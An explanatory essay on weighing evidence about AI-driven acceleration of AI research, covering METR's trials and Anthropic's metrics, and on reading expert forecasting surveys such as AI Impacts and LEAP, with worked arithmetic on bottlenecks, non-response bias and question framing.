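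So the trial that avoids self-report has lost the developers who would report the largest speedups. They passed up $50 an hour by refusing, which is weak evidence that AI helps them, although the first trial showed that people can be wrong about that. METR notes that some developers claim very high speedups and that such estimates have proved unreliable before. It is now redesigning the study. Until it has a better one, the measured 4 to 18 per cent is more useful as a rough floor for late 2025 than as an estimate of how much AI helps a keen user a year later.

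### What staff surveys measure

Anthropic's staff report far larger speedups. Their average estimate of their own uplift rose from about 1.25 to 4 over the seven months to April 2026. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

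METR gave these numbers very little weight. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the answers came from informal Slack polls that staff filled in with little effort. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and judged that the results gave little information about the level of risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. It also asked Anthropic for its leaders' own estimate of the figure, which would be more useful than another poll.

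A few very high answers can also pull the mean well above the typical answer. An earlier Anthropic system card, a document published with a new model, gave a median uplift of 2 among heavy users but a mean of more than 3. If nine people say 2 and one enthusiast says 20, the mean is 3.8, though nobody gave a figure close to that.

The wording of the question matters about as much. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use at work, the median respondent said that AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be honest. An engineer might use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would once have taken a week, though it was only worth an hour of her time and she would never have built it without AI. She can truthfully report that AI made her forty times as fast at that task, even though the dashboard added almost nothing to the company's research.

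The same respondents estimated the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, and it covers roughly the period when AI tools were slowing down the developers in METR's trial. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups were different people doing different work, but they are a reason to be suspicious of the starting point of any self-reported trend.

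### Why a fast task does not mean fast progress

Suppose every engineer's estimate were exactly right. It would still describe only the work that AI speeds up. If that work took up a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, it now takes *s*/*k*, while the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The whole job therefore becomes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 5, that is 1/(0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

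| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 12 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.7 | 10 |

If AI helps with 40 per cent of the work, making that part infinitely fast rather than five times faster adds little to the overall speedup, but if it helps with 90 per cent, the difference is large. It is therefore useful to ask the engineer what she still does herself and how much of her week that takes.

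At AI companies, some of the delay comes from supervising the AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), cites an Anthropic finding that about 80 per cent of the time in sessions with Claude is spent waiting for a human to respond. Other delays come from the research itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that a training run can take three months or more, and that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however quickly they come up with them.

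The formula can also be too pessimistic. It assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when code takes little effort to write, researchers can replace some of their thinking with experiments. The slow share of the work can also shrink. If the next model can do half of what remains, the work as a whole can speed up sharply, even if AI gets no faster at the tasks it was already doing.

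### Counting code, agents and automated work

Companies also publish counts of AI-written code, which look more solid than opinions but don't measure time saved. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits in January 2025. This is a real change in how the company works, but if writing code took up a fifth of a researcher's week, handing all of it to Claude would make the researcher at most 1.25 times as fast.

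The amount of code written may be better evidence of a speedup than who wrote it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Such a number is plausible under a simple model in which research output is code raised to the power *s*, multiplied by everything else raised to the power 1 − *s*. If *s* is a third and code rises eightfold while the rest stays the same, output doubles, because 2 is the cube root of 8. If *s* is a half, output rises to 2.8 times its original level.

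The weakest part of the estimate is the value it assigns to each line of code. If half the new code is padding, the true increase is fourfold, and with *s* at a third the uplift drops to 1.6. One reader who replied to Kwa described a related problem. His team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before, because the extra code goes into checking ideas that the team would once have dropped. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, so this should be treated as one informed estimate rather than METR's view.

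In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If an agent's workday produced as much as a person's, the organisation would be doing 6.7 times the work of its human staff, but the figure measures effort rather than output. Agents can spend days on failed attempts or on repeating each other's work, and switching to a cheaper model that needed twice as many attempts would raise the figure.

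Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much responsibility AI takes, on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI leads and people supervise from a distance. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, while more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above and none was fully autonomous.

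Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model might overrate work by systems like itself, and a new model might apply the scale differently from the last, which would distort the trend as well as the level. The index would be much better evidence if outsiders rated a sample of the same work by hand. It also doesn't convert directly into speed. Suppose, with invented speeds, that the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads goes ten times as fast, the 65 per cent that people still direct closely goes twice as fast, and the last 9 per cent doesn't change. The whole then takes 0.026 + 0.325 + 0.09, or 44 per cent of the original time, so it goes 2.3 times as fast. If the middle group goes only 1.2 times as fast, the overall speedup falls to 1.5 times, so the result depends more on that group than on the headline 26 per cent.

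### The measured pace of progress at Anthropic

One can measure how quickly the models themselves improve instead of adding up tasks. METR did this at Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

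That interval covers only statistical noise. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been better than its scores showed, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and that progress in the baseline years may have been slow.

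METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could explain how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI would be speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, the figure the AI Futures Project used. Outsiders are less able to check the share attributed to AI than any other step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it.

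Several other reported figures are easy to mistake for separate confirmations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three numbers come largely from one company's data and mostly depend on how many recent models each includes. Using only the public models, someone could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos.

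Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling in the rate of progress, defined as two years of progress at the old rate in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. The company's August risk report put the acceleration below 2, and METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already reached the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

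On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It said the determination relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the determination is partly a forecast. Outsiders can't check that forecast, since the filing doesn't specify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or the date.

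### Working back from progress to people

Anthropic's staff could be 12 times as productive even though its models are improving only about twice as fast, if that gain applies to about half of the work and AI barely helps with the rest. On the bottleneck formula, a 12-fold speedup of 52 per cent of the work makes the whole 1.9 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reconciles them differently. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. She notes that a model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on software improvements that use that power more efficiently. If both contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). If computing power contributed half as much as software, the factor is 2.5.

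Software progress in turn needs researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress varies with the square root of each, so tripling progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. She gives a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This multiple refers to researchers' speed, and she compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would get in each other's way.

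Her 10 is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, and she remarks on the match. It is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. With equal contributions, and before the adjustment for harder discoveries, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies a labour uplift of 2.6 to 25. Almost any poll result from Anthropic's staff would have fallen within that range.

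The two explanations matter for forecasts because they imply different bottlenecks. If half the work is still slow because people do it, the next model may take over some of it, and progress could jump. If experiments are the constraint, a better model helps only as far as it chooses better experiments or needs fewer. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and says it isn't confident. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. A forecaster should give both explanations some weight.

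### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project has the most explicit method for turning uplift into a date. The simplest form of the version it published in summer 2026 needs three numbers: today's coding uplift, how fast it is growing, and the uplift at which a company would have an automated coder. The model extrapolates uplift minus one, which is the part that AI adds, since an uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing.

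Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, or spring 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in the April staff survey | 13 |
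| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of METR's follow-up trial | 33 |
| Excess doubles every 2 months | 8 |
| Excess doubles every 8 months | 34 |
| Requirement is 32 instead of 20 | 25 |

Raising the requirement by more than half delays the date by only four months, even though it sounds like the most speculative of the three inputs. Today's uplift matters more, and the doubling time matters most. Each extra month of doubling time delays the date by more than four months.

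The doubling time is also the weakest step, because it comes largely from the staff surveys. Uplift in those surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of the longer trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

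He acknowledges that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the bias has been increasing. The bias may well have increased. An engineer who uses AI to finish her own code has a fair idea of how long the rest would have taken her. Once she hands over whole projects and no longer does such work by hand, she has to guess, and METR's first trial suggests that people get this guess wrong. If the true uplift in April was 2 instead of 4, the excess over 1 had doubled twice in seven months, or every 3.5 months before any correction for Mythos. If the true uplift was 1.5, the excess had doubled only once in those seven months.

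The group's full model partly addresses this. It allows growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the coding, and it combines the uplift method with two others, one that extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete and one that extrapolates the leading company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the group concedes that its members may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement should add only a little confidence.

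METR's November study gave the group a check that did not depend on staff impressions, and it found faster progress than even Kokotajlo's model had made likely. That suggests his summer estimate of today's uplift was too low, though METR's range is wide enough to leave doubt. The study is weaker evidence about the doubling time, since a single measurement can't show a growth rate. Anthropic has promised its own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI is speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Repeating METR's measurement by the same method in the spring of 2027 would narrow the range of likely dates more than another year of staff polls.

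## Reading a survey or panel of experts

Insiders' reports can overrepresent the most outspoken employees. Surveys avoid this problem because the organisers choose whom to ask before they know what anyone will say. But the people invited still decide whether to reply, and a small change in a question's wording can shift their answers by decades. A reader therefore needs to know who answered and exactly what they were asked.

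### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu (2026) reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 responses (10 per cent). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. Their combined forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

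That clean-up removed nearly a quarter of the responses. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had criticised another group's survey for apparently excluding 20 per cent of completed responses. That people should never have been invited is a better reason than most for excluding them, but it is worth checking how AI Impacts identified them.

According to the survey paper, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. A higher response rate would not fix this, since most of the missing people were never invited. Including them might not change the median much. For example, if 18,000 researchers in a field of 20,000 are evenly split on whether HLMI will arrive by 2042, and the other 2,000 are company insiders who all think it will, the share expecting it by then is 55 per cent instead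 of 50. The greater loss is that nobody can compare the insiders' views with everyone else's.

The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents had seen none of the progress of 2025 and 2026, including the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. Someone who read in autumn 2026 that "AI researchers expect HLMI by 2042" could easily mistake that for their current view.

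### What a 10 per cent response rate allows

Suppose, for simplicity, that half of the 1,580 respondents expect HLMI by 2042 and the other half expect it later. If they were a random sample of researchers, the margin of error on the 50% figure would be about 2.5 percentage points.

Survey respondents aren't a random sample of the people invited, because they chose to reply. If 10 per cent reply and half of them expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if none of the non-respondents expect it by then, to 95 per cent, if all of them do. In general, if a share *r* of those invited reply and a share *p* of them hold some view, the share among everyone invited lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

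The ends of that range are far-fetched. The true share could be 5 per cent only if every researcher who expects HLMI by 2042 replied and just one in nineteen of the others did. It is more useful to ask how strongly people's views would have to affect their willingness to reply to skew the result much.

| How much likelier those expecting HLMI by 2042 are to reply | True share expecting it by 2042, if half of respondents do |
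|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 40% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 19 times | 5% |

If people who expect a later date are keener to respond, the same figures apply in reverse, so a factor of 2 gives a true share of 67 per cent. The checks on non-response help a reader judge which rows are plausible.

### Checks on the people who did not answer

AI Impacts tries to make replying to its survey depend less on having an opinion. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Payment also helps, by attracting people who don't care about the topic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which the group offered $50 to some researchers and nothing to others. Those offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the group extended the offer to everyone.

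The 2023 records also show that of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing and 95 per cent of the rest finished it, so few can have left because of its contents. Some people may have recognised the group's name and deleted the email unread, although when Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, they made no systematic difference to the response rate. She admits that this was not a careful experiment.

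AI Impacts then looked up public details of many non-respondents to see how they differed from respondents. Women took part at about 66 per cent of the average rate, and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84 per cent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) adds that authors with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69 per cent of the average rate. The Asian figure matters most for dates, because that group expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America, but the error it causes is small. As a hypothetical example, if 40 per cent of those invited had studied in Asia and were 20 percentage points more likely than the others to expect HLMI by 2042, they would make up about 34 per cent of respondents. The survey would then understate the share expecting HLMI by 2042 by a little over one point.

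These comparisons can only detect bias linked to traits that AI Impacts can look up. A researcher who is fascinated by HLMI and one who finds the subject silly may have the same degree and number of citations. The possible effect of fascinated researchers is limited, though, because only 7.6 per cent of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Even if all of them gave dates earlier than the survey's median, removing them would lower the share of respondents giving dates before that median only from 50 to about 46 per cent.

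A survey may also miss sceptics who chose not to respond. In a comment below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), lilly argued that many researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median probability of extinction as everyone else. This is some reassurance that an excess of enthusiasts didn't skew that estimate, but it doesn't cover forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive or show what people who never replied believe.

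The obvious remedy for non-response is to ask the people who did not reply. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and worried that people who found the idea of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) confused would refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, did refuse, writing back that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. Two were from a list of the most-cited AI authors, and they expected HLMI earlier than that group's respondents had. The third had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI and expected HLMI 55 years later than the median for the conference group.

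Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but only three of the 28 non-respondents they followed up with answered, too few to provide much evidence either way. Anyone as hostile as Dreyfus was probably among the 25 who still did not answer.

Their response rates reveal a clearer problem. Of the people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65 per cent replied, compared with 10 per cent of the members of a Greek AI association. The conference-goers were a fifth of those invited but 42 per cent of those who answered. Their median date was 2040, while the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. The overall median was also 2040, so it mostly reflects the views of the keenest group.

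A better design would spend the money on fewer people. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic suggested choosing 4,000 researchers at random and paying each around $100 to respond. If 40 per cent replied, this would cost $160,000, not much more than the roughly $139,000 it would cost to pay every 2023 respondent $50. The widest possible range for an evenly split question would narrow from 5–95 per cent to 20–80 per cent. AI Impacts has also suggested paying some people much more than $50, to see whether those who respond only for the higher payment answer differently.

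Until someone does that, the 2024 result needs a wide margin of error. Most of the reassuring checks come from 2023, when 15 per cent replied, and the response rate has since fallen by a third. None of the measured differences in participation reaches a factor of 2, so it seems fair to read "half of respondents" as "between a third and two-thirds of the people invited". On that reading, 2042 is a tolerable summary of what published researchers thought, but a much less precise one than the sample size suggests.

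### Do optimists become AI researchers?

A survey of AI experts can be biased even if every expert responds, because of who chooses to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that the most optimistic of them go on to work on AGI. Experts would then give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had been taught everything the experts know.

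AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias from public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AGI researchers' median dates were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, whose dates were several decades earlier than those of people outside the field. AI Impacts concluded that published forecasts are probably too early "by roughly decades". Sarma and colleagues list the same bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, but they cite AI Impacts for it, so their review shouldn't count as independent evidence.

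AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the gaps just as well. People who work on a technology may expect it sooner because they understand it better. The sample is also small, with 41 statements since 2000, six of them from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. People who publish predictions unprompted are also unrepresentative, since an expert who expects nothing dramatic for a century has little reason to announce it.

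Groups of experts differ less when a survey asks them all the same question than they do in public statements. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the AGI conference-goers' median date was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' median. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the public statements was twice as large. If half of those ten years reflects real knowledge, a forecaster should move the conference-goers' date about five years later.

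LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, offers a more recent test. Its superforecasters earned that title by being accurate about other subjects, so enthusiasm for AI had little to do with their selection. If optimism had distorted the experts' dates by decades, the superforecasters should give much later ones. In spring 2026, their median for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters may have relied on the experts' views, and those who agreed to join an AI panel may be keener on AI than most, but the result makes it hard to justify adding twenty years to the dates in every expert survey.

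### How LEAP chose its panel

The institute picked experts it considered leading in their fields, rather than sampling a population, and asks them new questions every month. When it introduced the panel in late 2025, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier studies, and the institute reweights the group's answers to match the American population.

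This gives LEAP some advantages over a mass-emailed survey. The experts are more distinguished on average, they write explanations of their forecasts, and the institute can follow the same people over time. When it repeated a question about AI's impact after nine months, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so a change in their answers could not come from a change in who replied.

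The drawback is that the organisers chose whose forecasts the median summarises, and a different mix of experts might have given a different date. More than a third of the experts work on policy, and only 20 of the 339, or 6 per cent, work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute checked whether the mix mattered by comparing the groups' forecasts in the first three waves. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the groups largely expect the same future.

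The agreement between the groups is decent evidence that swapping some economists for computer scientists would change little. It also counts against the idea that optimists choose to work in AI, although economists who agree to forecast AI every month aren't typical. It is weak evidence about insiders at the leading companies, because three-quarters of the industry group work elsewhere. The groups can also agree with each other while experts within each group disagree. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI will substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved maths problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

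### Every task, or every occupation

The choice of question can change a survey's forecast by far more than any plausible correction for non-response. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the forecast was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, a difference of 56 years.

HLMI and full automation of labour have nearly the same definition. HLMI covers every task, while Grace and colleagues define full automation of labour by applying the same "better and more cheaply" standard to every occupation. For both, respondents should consider feasibility, not adoption, and leave out work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI, or before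 it.

AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the two questions get such different dates. It assigns questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the lead-up to the questions differs. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. Someone answering the HLMI question, which asks about "every task", may instead picture tasks like those in AI benchmarks. The HLMI question also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the other question does not.

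The gap is much smaller for early dates. In 2023 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and the same chance of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years compared with 69 between the medians. The wording therefore matters less to someone deciding how to prepare for an early arrival than to someone who wants a central estimate.

One other result from the 2023 survey mildly supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting the rest at the same speed gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 from the direct question about HLMI and 93 from the one about occupations. But the projection ignores any acceleration, and one area will reach human-level performance before all of them do.

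Neither question asks about transformative AI. Machines could change society as much as the industrial revolution did without being able to do every job, so a forecaster could expect the last occupation to be automated in 2098 and still expect transformative AI decades earlier. The later date is therefore weak evidence that transformative AI is far off. The gap between the dates does show that most respondents have no date already in mind. They work one out when asked, and the question's framing influences their answer.

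People reporting on a survey can also attach the wrong definition to it. When Sarma and colleagues discuss the AI Impacts gap, they describe HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, from a decade earlier, and it is far easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task better and more cheaply". The medians of the two surveys are therefore estimates for different milestones.

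### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also asks about the same milestone in two ways. Half of the respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The other half give the probability that it exists within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for years put the 50 per cent point in 2040, 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Respondents were assigned a version of the question at random, so the typical researcher would presumably have given either answer, depending on which version they received.

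Part of the difference may come from which answers each form makes easy to give. People asked for a year have to name one, and "20 years" sounds like a long time, whereas people asked for the chance within 20 years can write 30 per cent without feeling committed to anything. The form also affects how much of the answer comes from the respondent rather than the analysts. If a person gives probabilities of 10, 20 and 40 per cent for the three dates, their 50 per cent point lies beyond all of them, and its position depends on the curve that the analysts fit to the answers.

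Wording can have much larger effects on small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. Others, who first saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts notes that nobody else has reported such an extreme effect, and thinks that researchers used to numbers would be less easily swayed. Even so, there is more reason to doubt a low probability from a survey than a mid-range one.

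Framing distorts comparisons over time less, provided the wording stays the same. In 2023, even the framing that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, compared with 37 years in the previous year's combined forecast, so the wording can't explain the shift. A forecaster can therefore trust the shift toward earlier dates more than any particular date.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

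The headline from LEAP's spring 2026 survey was that experts expect AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the two-part question behind it. Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. They then named the year in which they expect this, if it happens. The median expert gave the event an 80 per cent probability, and the 2050 date assumes that it happens.

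To convert a conditional forecast into an overall probability, a reader has to multiply it by the probability of the condition. If transformative AI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 given that it arrives before 2100, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
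|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50 per cent around 2057, not 2050. That is when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The date is approximate, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date, and multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products.

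The AI Impacts date of 2042 depends on a different condition, that science continues undisrupted. The analysts treat an answer of "never" as an enormously distant date, so the figure already allows for HLMI not arriving. The fair comparison is therefore between 2042 and about 2057, a wider gap than the headlines suggest. The gap is surprising because LEAP's milestone looks easier in most respects, since it excludes physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person. However, the system must be commercially available and meet the 90 per cent standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of a panel must also agree that this has happened, which could take years of argument. A footnote in the institute's summary adds to the confusion by describing the milestone differently, as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

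Another question in the same wave comes closer to transformative AI. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on the writer Nate Silver's scale, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, for which the institute has given the example of the industrial revolution. Experts on average gave 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10, the highest. Together these make a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will at least match the industrial revolution's, while the same panel's answers about AGI imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

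Both can be right if AI can transform society without meeting LEAP's demanding definition of AGI. The mismatch may also be partly a framing effect, or come from comparing an average with medians. Whatever the explanation, the 35 per cent is a better starting point for LEAP's view on transformative AI than the AGI median, which would make the panel look considerably more cautious than it is.

### Votes reported as probabilities

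The results in LEAP's first report, in the autumn of 2025, were easy to misread in a subtler way, and the institute itself misread them. It had described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress a 28 per cent chance.

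*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the survey's scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loaded dishwashers. The critic thought this was advanced enough to anchor respondents on fast progress, and wanted an option in which AI more or less stagnated. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so anyone expecting less progress than the slow scenario could still pick it. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

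The critic's worry was reasonable, but the critic had not measured how much the options influenced the answers. That would require asking a second version of the question with a more modest slow scenario. The reply did accept that the results needed the words "best matching", because putting 23 per cent on the rapid scenario being the closest of three is a weaker claim than putting 23 per cent on everything in it coming true.

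The critic then noticed that the experts had forecast vote shares, not probabilities. The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so an average answer of 23 per cent doesn't measure how likely a scenario is. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote and be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Three hypothetical experts each expect rapid progress to get 23 per cent of the votes, on average, and each counts a scenario as having happened if it gets the most votes. They could still give very different probabilities that rapid progress will happen.

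- One is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23 per cent of panellists will pick "rapid" whatever happens. Her probability that rapid progress wins is zero.
- Another thinks the answer will be obvious to everybody, so that "rapid" gets either all of the votes or none. His probability is 23 per cent.
- A third expects a three-way split in which "rapid" narrowly wins with just over a third of the votes, or else gets none. Her probability can be as high as 69 per cent, because 0.69 × 1/3 is 0.23.

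The original wording was right only for the expert who thinks everyone will agree. Even he would have written zero instead of 23 if he read the question as asking for the most likely vote share.

The institute asked in this roundabout way because nobody can measure objectively whether 2030 is closer to "moderate" or "rapid", but it can count votes and reward the panellists who predict them well. The report's author at first defended presenting the shares as probabilities on these grounds. By 2 December 2025, after further criticism, including from a forum writer called titotal, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but less useful to a forecaster, who can't turn it into odds without guessing how much the panel will disagree.

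LEAP's AGI question also depends on panellists' votes, but respondents give the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80 per cent is a probability. The two questions look alike in a summary, and readers can tell them apart only by checking the wording.

### A checklist for a new survey

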